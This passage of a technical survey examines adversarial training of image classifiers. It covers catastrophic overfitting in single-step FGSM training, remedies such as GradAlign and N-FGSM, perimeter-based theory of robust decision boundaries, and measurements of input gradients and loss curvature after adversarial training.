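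Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples pushed out to the corners of the ε-box, which removed the smaller changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety is unnecessary.

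Their own explanation was that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a step of 10/255 and ε = 8/255, the average ℓ2 length is about the same as if every pixel moved by 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% with early stopping, nearly the same as the 45.60% for random starts.

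Random starts prevent collapse only at smaller perturbation budgets. In tests, FGSM training with random starts worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM, so adding a second gradient step does not always prevent collapse.

### Straighter gradients or more noise

If curvature inside the ball makes FGSM fail, training can penalise it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds this term to the FGSM loss, where η is a random perturbation within the budget:

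1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

In the worked example, the slope is 4 at the clean image and −2 at t = 0.75, so a penalty on changes in direction can respond to a bump that the loss at t = 1 does not reveal. GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It also took roughly three times as long to train as FGSM, because the update differentiates through a gradient.

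de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got a similar effect with a much cheaper change, called N-FGSM. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step of size ε from there, and does not clip the result back into the ε-ball. A pixel can therefore move by up to 3ε during training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the method avoided the collapse and matched or beat GradAlign's robustness at about a third of the cost, although a few of the largest budgets needed different settings.

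N-FGSM casts doubt on the idea that random starts work only by shortening the perturbation, since its perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM. Success seems to depend on the balance between the noise and the gradient step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% PGD accuracy, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Plots of the loss after N-FGSM training looked about as smooth as after GradAlign, so de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise also keeps the loss close to linear. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also arrived at using noise, by simplifying GradAlign until only the noise was left.

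The results on ImageNet are less consistent. At ε = 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse to 0.08%, while random starts gave 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen random-start training collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement, which is a reason not to trust a ranking of these methods from one run.

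### Which images set it off?

Some training images contribute more to the collapse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained on subsets of images sorted by the size of their input gradients. At ε = 12/255, the subsets with large gradients led to a collapse and those with small gradients did not, which suggests adjusting the step size for each image. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately triggered the collapse by adding features to natural images. These features helped identify the class but were not enough on their own for robust classification.

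Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to images that the network is unsure about. They divided each minibatch into four groups by the network's confidence in its predictions, and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when the larger budget was used on images the network was confident about, but was prone to collapse when it was used on the least confident group, most of which was misclassified. They suggest that the network starts relying on artefacts of the perturbation when it has not yet learned what is in the image.

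Their method uses a budget of 4/255 for the images the network classifies least confidently and 12/255 for those it classifies most confidently. With their settings, this affects only about eight images at each end of the confidence range in a minibatch of 128. The method also changes the target labels for misclassified images and penalises differences between the network's scores before and after the gradient step.

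The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for several methods at ε = 8/255, using the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy. TDAT is the 2024 method whose framework they used for their analysis, and FGSM-PGK starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training.

| Method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| GradAlign | 80.45% | 47.63% | 43.92% |
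| N-FGSM | 80.35% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.52% | 55.36% | 48.94% |
| TDAT | 82.46% | 55.41% | 48.06% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 82.67% | 59.33% | 48.08% |

The new method leads TDAT by almost four points under PGD but by only 0.02 points under AutoAttack, where FGSM-PGK beats both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder for PGD, which accepts any wrong class, to change the prediction, but may still leave images easier to push towards one particular class. If so, the method has mostly become better at resisting PGD. The AutoAttack score is still far from zero, so this is not a catastrophic collapse, but testing only with PGD would repeat the older mistake on a smaller scale.

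### Does a clean loss prevent the collapse?

In the worked example, adding clean images to the loss would not rule out the degenerate solution. The loss is zero both at the clean image and after the full step, so the composite loss is zero for every α, however high the loss rises between those two points. A clean term could still change which solution training finds.

Experiments also show that a clean term in the loss does not reliably prevent failure. Kurakin and colleagues' network and Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer both failed even though clean images had about 77% and 50% of the weight, respectively. Neither experiment tracked a sudden collapse during training, so they provide little evidence about whether a clean term could delay one. Kurakin and colleagues' comparison of different shares of adversarial images comes closest to a direct test, but it measured only accuracy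 against one-step attacks.

Pan's 2026 one-step method includes a clean loss and stays robust, but it also penalizes score differences, so we can't attribute its robustness to the clean loss alone.

A clean term may even make a collapse harder to notice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on Tiny ImageNet, which used only adversarial examples, the collapsed network had 26.2% clean accuracy, compared with 46.3% after two-step PGD training. A clean loss would probably have prevented much of that drop, making the collapse less visible. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy often didn't drop noticeably anyway. Wong and colleagues' collapsed network had 85.18% clean accuracy, and their robust one had 85.32%.

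## What does a smooth boundary mean, and why should adversarial training produce one?

Catastrophic overfitting leaves a network whose loss curves sharply inside the ε-ball, and remedies such as GradAlign work by keeping the loss nearly linear there. Whether this means adversarial training succeeds by making the classifier smooth depends on the definition of "smooth". Researchers use the word for at least four different properties, and a classifier can have some of them without the others.

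### Four properties called smoothness

A classifier has small input gradients if its loss or its scores change little when the input moves. The gradient describes this behaviour at a single point. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the output, per unit of change in the input, between any two points in a neighbourhood.

Low loss curvature means that the gradient changes slowly as the input moves. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values, describes this change, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The loss can be steep without being curved, like a ramp, or curved at a point where it is level, like the top of a hill.

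Boundary curvature describes only the decision boundary, not the loss away from it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures it with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the direction perpendicular to the boundary turns as one moves along it. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called the principal curvatures, are all zero where the boundary is flat and all have size 1/r on a sphere of radius r.

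Finally, a boundary can be smooth in the sense of being short. With two input values, the boundary is a curve, which has a length. For CIFAR-10 images, it is a 3,071-dimensional surface, and "length" here also refers to the size of that surface.

Four toy classifiers on a square with sides of length 1 show that a classifier can have some of these properties and lack others. Each predicts one class where its score is positive and the other where its score is negative. In the formulas, x₁ is the horizontal position and r is the distance from the centre.

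| Score | Boundary | Steepest slope of the score | Largest curvature of the score | Curvature of the boundary | Length of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.5 | One straight line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10(x₁ − 0.5) | The same line | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01(0.01 − r²) | A circle of radius 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.63 |
| sin(10πx₁) | Nine parallel lines | 31 | 987 | 0 | 9 |

The circle has the gentlest slopes and the most sharply curved boundary. The sine function has the most uneven scores, yet its boundary consists of straight lines. This is possible because boundary curvature is a ratio. Let F be the difference between the two highest scores, with gradient ∇F and Hessian H. In a direction v along the boundary, where v has length 1, the curvature is, up to its sign,

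vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂

Dividing every score by a hundred shrinks the top and the bottom of this fraction equally, so the boundary stays as it was.

The loss also adds its own curvature. The logistic regression classifier used in earlier examples has a straight boundary, but its loss Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2.4 at the example input because the logistic loss is curved. In ReLU networks, the scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The boundary consists of flat facets and bends only where they join.

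### Margin and flatness in weight space

None of these properties is the same as the margin. A boundary can lie close to the data or far from it, whether it is straight or jagged. Small loss gradients don't guarantee a large margin either. In the logistic example, multiplying both weights by ten makes the score ten times steeper but reduces the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient from 1.25 to 0.0008, because the classifier now assigns its answer a probability close to 1. The ℓ∞ margin stays at 0.22.

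Margin and boundary curvature constrain each other in one respect. Paiton and colleagues point out that, at the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary cannot curve around the image more tightly than a sphere whose radius is the margin. A tighter curve would bring another part of the boundary closer to the image. But a bump that points towards the image can be arbitrarily sharp.

Other researchers call a loss smooth or flat when it changes gently with the network's weights θ. This flatness matters for optimisation and can conflict with flatness in the input. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) traced the conflict to how the worst perturbation moves when the weights change. In the logistic example with a first weight of 3, changing the second weight from −0.01 to 0.01 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 makes the worst value of the second input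 jump from 0.3 to 0.1, and the weight gradient jumps with it. Under an ℓ2 budget of the same size, that value moves by less than 0.001.

For deep networks, Kanai and colleagues concluded that flattening the loss in input space can make the weight gradient change faster. A flatter peak has a less definite top, so a small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation a long way. Their adversarial training was faster and reached higher robust accuracy with EntropySGD, an optimiser that smooths the loss over nearby weights. An adversarially trained network can therefore be smooth in its inputs even where its loss changes sharply with its weights.

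### A penalty on the input gradient

The simplest argument that adversarial training produces smoothness concerns input gradients. When the loss is nearly linear across the ε-ball, the attack raises it by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, and the composite loss gives that increase a weight of 1 − α:

composite loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) derives this penalty for pure adversarial training. In its account, the clean loss orients the decision boundary, and the penalty smooths the classifier around the data by keeping its local Lipschitz constant small. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient is the gradient of the correct class's probability, divided by that probability, with the sign flipped. The same slope in the probability therefore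 adds more to the penalty on images where the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

The approximation depends on α and ε only through the product (1 − α)ε. To first order, an equal mixture at ε = 8/255 should therefore smooth the network about as much as pure adversarial training at ε = 4/255. The two are not identical, because the worst point at 8/255 lies further from the clean input, where the loss may have curved upwards. In the logistic example, giving the adversarial loss half the weight at ε = 0.1 produces a penalty of 0.075, compared with 0.069 for full weight at ε = 0.05.

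The norm in the penalty depends on the attack. An ℓ∞ budget leads to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ2 budget leads to the ℓ2 norm, which is never larger. Helland and VanHoudnos infer that an ℓ∞ attacker smooths most strongly, but that holds at equal ε, and the usual budgets are far from equal. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ penalty is (8/255)‖g‖₁ and the ℓ2 penalty is 0.5‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. If g has the same size at all 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ penalty is about three and a half times the ℓ2 penalty. If g is concentrated on a single value, the ℓ∞ penalty is about a sixteenth of the ℓ2 penalty. The two are equal when g is spread evenly over about 254 values. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore allows steep gradients as long as they involve few pixels.

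The gradient penalty also differs from a penalty on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained their digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. When they instead added an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, was too strong and left the network stuck at over 5% training error. A weight penalty assumes that an attacker can exploit every weight at once, while the gradient penalty depends only on how sensitive the whole network is at an actual image.

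*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) provides direct evidence that the approximation captures much of what adversarial training does. It compared networks trained with an explicit gradient penalty with networks trained on adversarial examples, including iteratively generated ones, and found equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability for all of them.

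### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimated increase in loss is easy to check in the logistic example, because the exact worst-case loss is known. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 1.249, so at ε = 0.1 the first-order estimate is 0.125. Adding the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, raises the estimate to 0.148, compared with a true increase of 0.150.

| ε | First-order estimate | With the curvature term | True increase |
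|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.357 |
| 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.874 | 0.954 |

The first-order estimate grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε². At ε = 0.1, the first-order estimate misses 17% of the increase, and at ε = 0.4 it misses almost half. Its relative error depends on how much the gradient changes across the ball compared with its size at the centre.

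Very confident predictions can make the estimate much worse. With the weights multiplied by ten, the estimated increase at ε = 0.1 is 0.00008, but the true increase is 0.0025, about thirty times as much. This is because the gradient is almost zero at the image but larger a short distance away.

The estimate can also be too high. On the one-dimensional bump from the previous section, an explicit gradient penalty would add 4 to the training loss, the rise predicted from the slope at the image, while FGSM training would add nothing. The two methods agree while the loss is close to linear, and start to differ just when catastrophic overfitting begins. The linear approximation is poor even for a standard CIFAR-10 network, since PGD fools it much more often than FGSM does.

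### Adversarial risk as a perimeter

We can infer little about the shape of the boundary from small gradients at the training images. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) proves a result about that shape without using a linear approximation. It uses 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and allows the classifier to be any region A of the input space, with inputs inside A labeled 1 and all others labeled 0. The clean risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input. The adversarial risk is the probability that the ε-ball around the input contains a misclassified point.

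Take an input with label 0. The attacker succeeds if any point less than ε away lies in A. Either the input is in A itself, which is a clean mistake already, or it lies outside A but close to it. Swapping the two sides gives the same argument for label 1. Adding up the cases gives

adversarial risk = clean risk + ε · Per_ε(A)

ε · Per_ε(A) = P(label 0, outside A, less than ε from A) + P(label 1, inside A, less than ε from the outside)

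This holds for every region A and any way of measuring distance. The same split into clean error and boundary error motivated TRADES, but here the boundary error is expressed geometrically.

Per_ε is a kind of perimeter, because a strip of width ε along a boundary has an area of about ε times the boundary's length. It is nonlocal, since it depends on everything within ε of the boundary on either side, and it measures the amount of data there instead of the area. As ε shrinks, each piece of boundary becomes weighted in proportion to the total density of data there, because the outer strip contributes the density of label-0 inputs and the inner strip contributes that of label-1 inputs. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) reviews this limit.

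A boundary that is "short" by this measure may be long by ordinary measures. A straight line that separates two classes but cuts through the boxes around many of the points scores high, while a winding line that avoids every box scores zero, however long it is. Adversarial training shortens the boundary near the data, which can make it longer and more winding elsewhere. This explains the apparent conflict with Mądry and colleagues, who expected robust classification to need a more complicated boundary.

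With a clean weight of α, the composite version of the risk is

α · clean risk + (1 − α) · adversarial risk = clean risk + (1 − α) · ε · Per_ε(A)

Mixing clean examples into the loss weakens the perimeter term, just as it weakens the gradient penalty. It lowers the penalty for data in the strip but leaves the strip's width at ε.

### Keeping or deleting an island

A one-dimensional example shows how the perimeter term affects small details. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every label is 0, except on an interior island of width 0.05, where 60% of the labels are 1. The most accurate classifier predicts 1 on the island and 0 elsewhere. A simpler classifier predicts 0 everywhere.

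A classifier that keeps the island misclassifies 40% of the inputs in it, for a clean risk of 0.02. Deleting the island misclassifies the other 60% instead, for a clean risk of 0.03. Keeping it therefore lowers the clean risk by 0.01.

Now let ε = 0.02. Outside the island, two strips of width 0.02 contain only label-0 inputs, so they add 0.04 to the penalty. Inside it, two strips of the same width contain inputs that have label 1 with probability 0.6, so they add 0.024.

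| Classifier | Clean risk | Perimeter term | Adversarial risk | Equal mixture (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the island | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.052 |
| Deletes the island | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Keeping the island lowers the composite risk only if (1 − α) × 0.064 is less than 0.01, which requires α to exceed about 0.84. Trimming or widening the island never gives a lower risk than both keeping it unchanged and removing it. Even the 77% clean weight that Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet would be too low to favor keeping the island.

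Adversarial training can delete a real but narrow subclass as well as noise, which lowers clean accuracy. If every label on the island were 1, keeping it whole would still give an adversarial risk of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for deleting it. A smaller perturbation budget protects such a subclass. With ε = 0.002, the perimeter term for the original island is only 0.0064, and even pure adversarial training keeps an island there.

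The same calculation applies to a single mislabelled training point. Suppose that a point wrongly labelled 1 has k correctly labelled neighbours within ε, all with label 0 and all otherwise safe from attack. Fitting the wrong label with a tiny island removes one clean error on the training set, but adds the mislabelled point and its k neighbours to the perimeter term. The island therefore lowers the composite risk when α is greater than k/(k + 1). With one neighbour, an equal mixture gives the same risk with or without the island. With no neighbours, any positive clean weight favours memorising the label.

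The penalty for keeping two islands also depends on how close they are. *Nonlocal perimeters and variations* (2025) examines when the perimeter of a region equals the sum of the perimeters of its parts. If label-0 data can occur anywhere, the paper's criterion is that the parts lie at least 2ε apart. Two islands like the one above with a gap of 0.03 are closer than the required 0.04, so their outer strips overlap by 0.01 and the penalty for keeping both is 0.118 instead of 0.128. A penalty based on ordinary length would not depend on the gap.

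### How smooth is the best boundary?

A short boundary could still have corners. For Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues proved that for every ε some region with the lowest possible adversarial risk has a boundary of class C^{1,1/3}. Near any of its points, such a boundary is the graph of a differentiable function whose slope changes by at most a constant times d^{1/3} between two points a small distance d apart. This rules out corners but does not limit the curvature, since a slope that changes like d^{1/3} can change infinitely fast at a point. A bound on curvature would need d in place of d^{1/3} (class C^{1,1}), and Bungert and colleagues left open whether such a solution always exists.

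The proof uses two operations on A, the region classified as label 1. "Closing" A fills every gap too narrow for an ε-ball to enter from outside, and "opening" A removes every part too thin to contain an ε-ball. A label-0 input is safe if it is at least ε from A, and closing does not change which inputs meet this condition. A label-1 input is safe if its whole ε-ball lies in A, and closing can make more of these inputs safe but never fewer. The same holds for opening with the labels exchanged, so neither operation can raise the adversarial risk. If A was already optimal, so is every region between its opened and closed versions, which leaves room to draw a smooth boundary.

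This argument covers only pure adversarial training. Opening and closing can both raise the clean risk, and the composite risk includes a share of it, so a large clean weight can preserve details that an attacker could always exploit. With ε = 0.03, for instance, the island is too narrow to contain an ε-ball, which is 0.06 wide, so opening removes it. But its perimeter term is 0.09, so at α = 0.95 the penalty is only 0.0045 and the composite risk is lower with the island in place.

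The result also does not apply to every optimal classifier. Bungert and colleagues give an example with four data points at (±ε, ±ε), where opposite corners have the same label. Any region that contains the balls around the two label-1 points and avoids the balls around the other two has zero adversarial risk, so the boundary can be arbitrarily jagged in the gaps between the balls. The same is true of any training set where differently labelled points lie at least 2ε apart. Any smoothness a network shows in such gaps must come from its architecture and optimiser, or from limits on what it can represent.

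### A boundary that moves like a soap film

A perimeter penalty applied repeatedly should gradually straighten the boundary. Mathematicians call the idealised version mean curvature flow. Each point of the boundary moves at a speed equal to the local mean curvature, in the direction that shortens the boundary. Bumps and dents flatten out, and a circle shrinks until it vanishes. In two dimensions with evenly spread data, a circle of radius 0.1 starts moving inwards at speed 10 and vanishes at time 0.005.

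In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) connected this process to adversarial training with a modified scheme. The scheme starts from the most accurate classifier. Each round uses the previous classifier's predictions as labels and finds a new region with a small perimeter. The penalty for disagreeing with a previous prediction grows with the input's distance from the old boundary. As ε goes to zero and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, the boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow as long as that flow stays smooth. The weighting adds a drift towards places with less data.

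This is the closest the theory comes to deriving low boundary curvature, but it has two important gaps. First, the repeated scheme relies on a distance term that ordinary adversarial training lacks. Without that term, a smooth boundary would not move at all in the scheme once ε is small enough. Second, the flow runs through a sequence of fully solved problems, while a training loop makes many small weight updates on one problem. Bungert, Laux and Stinson suggest only that adversarial training may work because it shortens the boundary locally.

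The proof also assumes that the balls are Euclidean and that the data densities vary smoothly and never reach zero. Bungert and Schmitt describe a later scheme that separates the time step from the width of the strip. The resulting flow remains nonlocal, so how a boundary point moves depends on its surroundings.

### How far can smoothing move the boundary?

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give a limit on how far adversarial training can move a boundary while shortening it, for flexible classifiers and 0-1 loss. They compare the robust classifier, which has the lowest adversarial risk, with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean risk. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, every point of the robust boundary is within a constant times ε of it. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the limit is a constant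 times √ε.

The result requires one label to become steadily more likely than the other with distance from the Bayes boundary. It also assumes that the densities are smooth, and the jump in probability at the edge of the island violates this assumption. Still, the island illustrates why the constants matter, because its boundary disappears at ε = 0.02 but remains at ε = 0.002.

The new rates are a large improvement on an earlier bound, which was proportional to ε^{1/(d+2)}, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so the earlier bound is useless. The new factors are 0.03 and 0.18, although for smooth boundaries the constant typically grows in proportion to d. The version for finite datasets requires at least about ε^{−1.5d} samples, which for CIFAR-10 is more than 10^6,900. These conditions are only sufficient, and far fewer samples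 may be enough in practice, but the theorem provides no guarantee for a training set of 50,000 images.

### Corners that an ℓ∞ budget allows

Most adversarial training uses an ℓ∞ budget, so whether a boundary counts as short depends on its direction as well as its length. In two dimensions, the points within ε of a vertical or horizontal line form a strip that extends ε to each side. For a diagonal line, the strip extends √2 · ε to each side, because the attacker can change both values by ε at once.

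A diagonal and a staircase with vertical and horizontal steps can both join opposite corners of a unit square. The diagonal has length 1.41 and the staircase has length 2. If the data are evenly spread and the steps are much larger than ε, the diagonal has the smaller perimeter term under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the strip around the diagonal is 1.41 times as wide, so replacing the staircase with the diagonal does not reduce the perimeter term, however many corners the staircase has.

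Morris and colleagues account for this by defining regular shapes separately for each norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, these include some polygons and, most simply, a box. A box-shaped class region therefore has the better rate, proportional to ε, despite its corners.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, brought the theory closer to actual networks by studying those with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They minimised the sum of a clean loss, a perimeter-like penalty and weight decay. As the data and the network's width grow and both penalties shrink at matching rates, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest clean risk. If several classifiers tie, the limit is one that minimises a combination of complexity and average gradient size. For an ℓ∞ attacker, gradient size is measured by the ℓ1 norm, as in the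 first-order derivation.

A penalty on the ℓ1 norm favours sparse gradients, with most entries near zero. The gradient of the score is perpendicular to the boundary, so where the gradient has a single nonzero entry, the boundary is parallel to the other axes. In a two-dimensional example from Lunk and colleagues, one strip has no clear best boundary. Standard training produced a boundary there that oscillated to fit individual points, while adversarial training produced a shorter one with stretches parallel to the axes. The second boundary is smoother in the sense that it is shorter, but it has corners.

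They also trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ budgets, with five random seeds per budget. Even a small budget clearly reduced the ℓ1 norm of the input gradients and made them sparser, while clean accuracy stayed close to that of standard training. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Hoyer sparsity, a second measure, also rose with the ℓ∞ budget. Neither training against ℓ2 attacks nor weight decay increased it, which supports the explanation based on the norm.

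### From the theorem to a training loop

The perimeter identity is exact for 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient, so real training uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also increases when an attack makes a correct prediction less confident or a wrong one worse, even when no boundary is nearby. Lunk and colleagues note that with such losses their perimeter-like objective is a variant of adversarial training, broadly similar to TRADES. Its results on CIFAR-10 were very similar to those of ordinary adversarial training, which suggests the difference may not matter much in practice.

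The identity holds for any region, including one that a neural network produces. The results about the best region apply less readily to networks, because they assume the classifier can take any shape. A network has a fixed architecture, and changing its weights to remove one island also changes its predictions elsewhere. Lunk and colleagues narrow this gap only for networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width. Their proof covers two classes, though they expect it to extend to more.

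Finally, the identity assumes an attack that always finds a mistake if the ball contains one. PGD may miss some, and FGSM can miss nearly all of them. In the one-dimensional bump, the misclassified stretch in the middle is right next to a clean image, so the exact perimeter term would count that image as vulnerable. A one-step attack jumps past the stretch, so the training loss does not include this error.

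## Do measurements find smoother boundaries after adversarial training?

The perimeter results describe ideal classifiers that can take any shape. For trained networks, researchers have measured input gradients, local Lipschitz constants, loss curvature and boundary curvature. They generally find that adversarial training makes an image classifier smoother near its test images. The training may still make the whole boundary more complicated.

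### Gradients and Lipschitz constants

The size of the input gradient is the easiest property to measure. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) averaged the gradient's ℓ1 norm over 10,000 ImageNet validation images for publicly released models, including ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and two Swin networks, which are vision transformers.

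| Network | Gradient norm, standard training | Gradient norm, adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 59.6% |

The adversarially trained networks have gradients 53 to 104 times smaller. The standard networks all scored 0% under AutoAttack.

A small gradient at a single image is much weaker evidence. Ten-step PGD failed to fool the standard ResNet-50 on 0.25% of the images. The average gradient norm on those images was only 0.03, far below the averages for the robust networks, yet AutoAttack still fooled the network on them. The gradients were probably small because the network was extremely confident, which flattens the loss at the image without moving the boundary further away.

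Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked across the whole ε-ball instead. For each test image, they searched for the point x′ that gives the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f(x) is the list of the network's outputs, and then averaged these values over the test set. The search takes ten gradient steps, so it can underestimate the true maximum. The table shows this empirical Lipschitz constant and the accuracy under ten-step PGD, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet.

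| Training | CIFAR-10 constant | CIFAR-10 under PGD | Restricted ImageNet constant | Restricted ImageNet under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 0.00% | 32,229 | 7.89% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 28.5 | 21.32% | 887 | 62.14% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 94.7 | 22.05% | 4,796 | 52.62% |
| Pure adversarial | 26.2 | 43.51% | 288 | 82.25% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.66% | 2,145 | 79.90% |
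| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 46.63% | 397 | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.58% | 201 | 82.13% |

Pure adversarial training lowered the constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. A stronger TRADES penalty lowered it further. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise reports that, for a given architecture in its collection of released models, standard training produced much less smooth classifiers than robust training did, both at the output and in the intermediate layers.

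However, the constant is only loosely related to robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but its robust accuracy was half as high. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a constant seven times that of pure adversarial training but was only 2.4 points less accurate under attack. This may be partly because the constant doesn't account for how far apart the class scores are, so rescaling the scores changes the constant without moving the boundary.

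### Curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured loss curvature before and after adversarial training. They fine-tuned 18-layer networks that had already had standard training, using adversarial examples for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from trained networks helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They described no clean term in the fine-tuning loss.

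The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, so computing it in full is expensive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead estimated its product with a direction z from two gradients:

Hz ≈ [ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ] / h

Enough such products give the eigenvalues. The method also has an advantage over the exact Hessian, because it measures how the gradient changes over a distance h instead of at a single point.

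This matters for ReLU networks because their scores are piecewise linear. However the network was trained, the exact Hessian of its scores is zero except where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose a score rises with slope 1 for a distance of 0.1 and with slope 5 after that. Its second derivative at the starting point is 0, but the estimate with h = 0.2 is (5 − 1)/0.2 = 20.

Cross-entropy adds some curvature of its own, but the exact value at a confidently classified image can still be misleadingly small. In the logistic regression example, multiplying the weights by ten lowers the loss Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 2.4 to 0.02, as if the loss had become almost linear. Finite differences with a step of h = 0.3 straight towards the boundary give 3.0 for the original classifier and 55 for the scaled one, which better reflects how sharply the loss rises near the boundary. However, these estimates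 depend on h. In the ReLU example, h = 1 would give 4 instead of 20, so eigenvalues that two papers measured with different steps are not comparable.

On both datasets, fine-tuning greatly reduced the eigenvalues averaged over 100 random test images. Only a few eigenvalues had been large before fine-tuning, so the original loss curved sharply in a few directions and very little in the rest.

If the loss is nearly linear across the ε-ball, one gradient step should do almost as much damage as many. The CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 4/255 fit this prediction:

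| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this somewhat paradoxical because the network became more robust, yet a simple attack now worked about as well as a complex one. The loss is probably less linear over longer distances. At twice this budget, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network still had a gap of about ten points, although the network and the training attack were both different.

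Another measurement suggests that most of the remaining curvature comes from the loss function. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between the input gradient and the direction of greatest curvature rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after fine-tuning. For two random directions, it would be about 0.02. In logistic regression, the cosine is exactly 1 because the scores are linear and the cross-entropy loss curves only along the weight vector. A cosine of 0.90 would be expected if the fine-tuned network's scores were close to linear.

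But these eigenvalues describe the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its boundary. The two logistic classifiers above have the same boundary, but their estimated curvatures differ by a factor of 18. *RobustBench* found that most networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks are underconfident, so lower confidence may account for some of the drop in loss curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked flatter and further from the image after fine-tuning, but they did not measure the boundary's curvature in this study.

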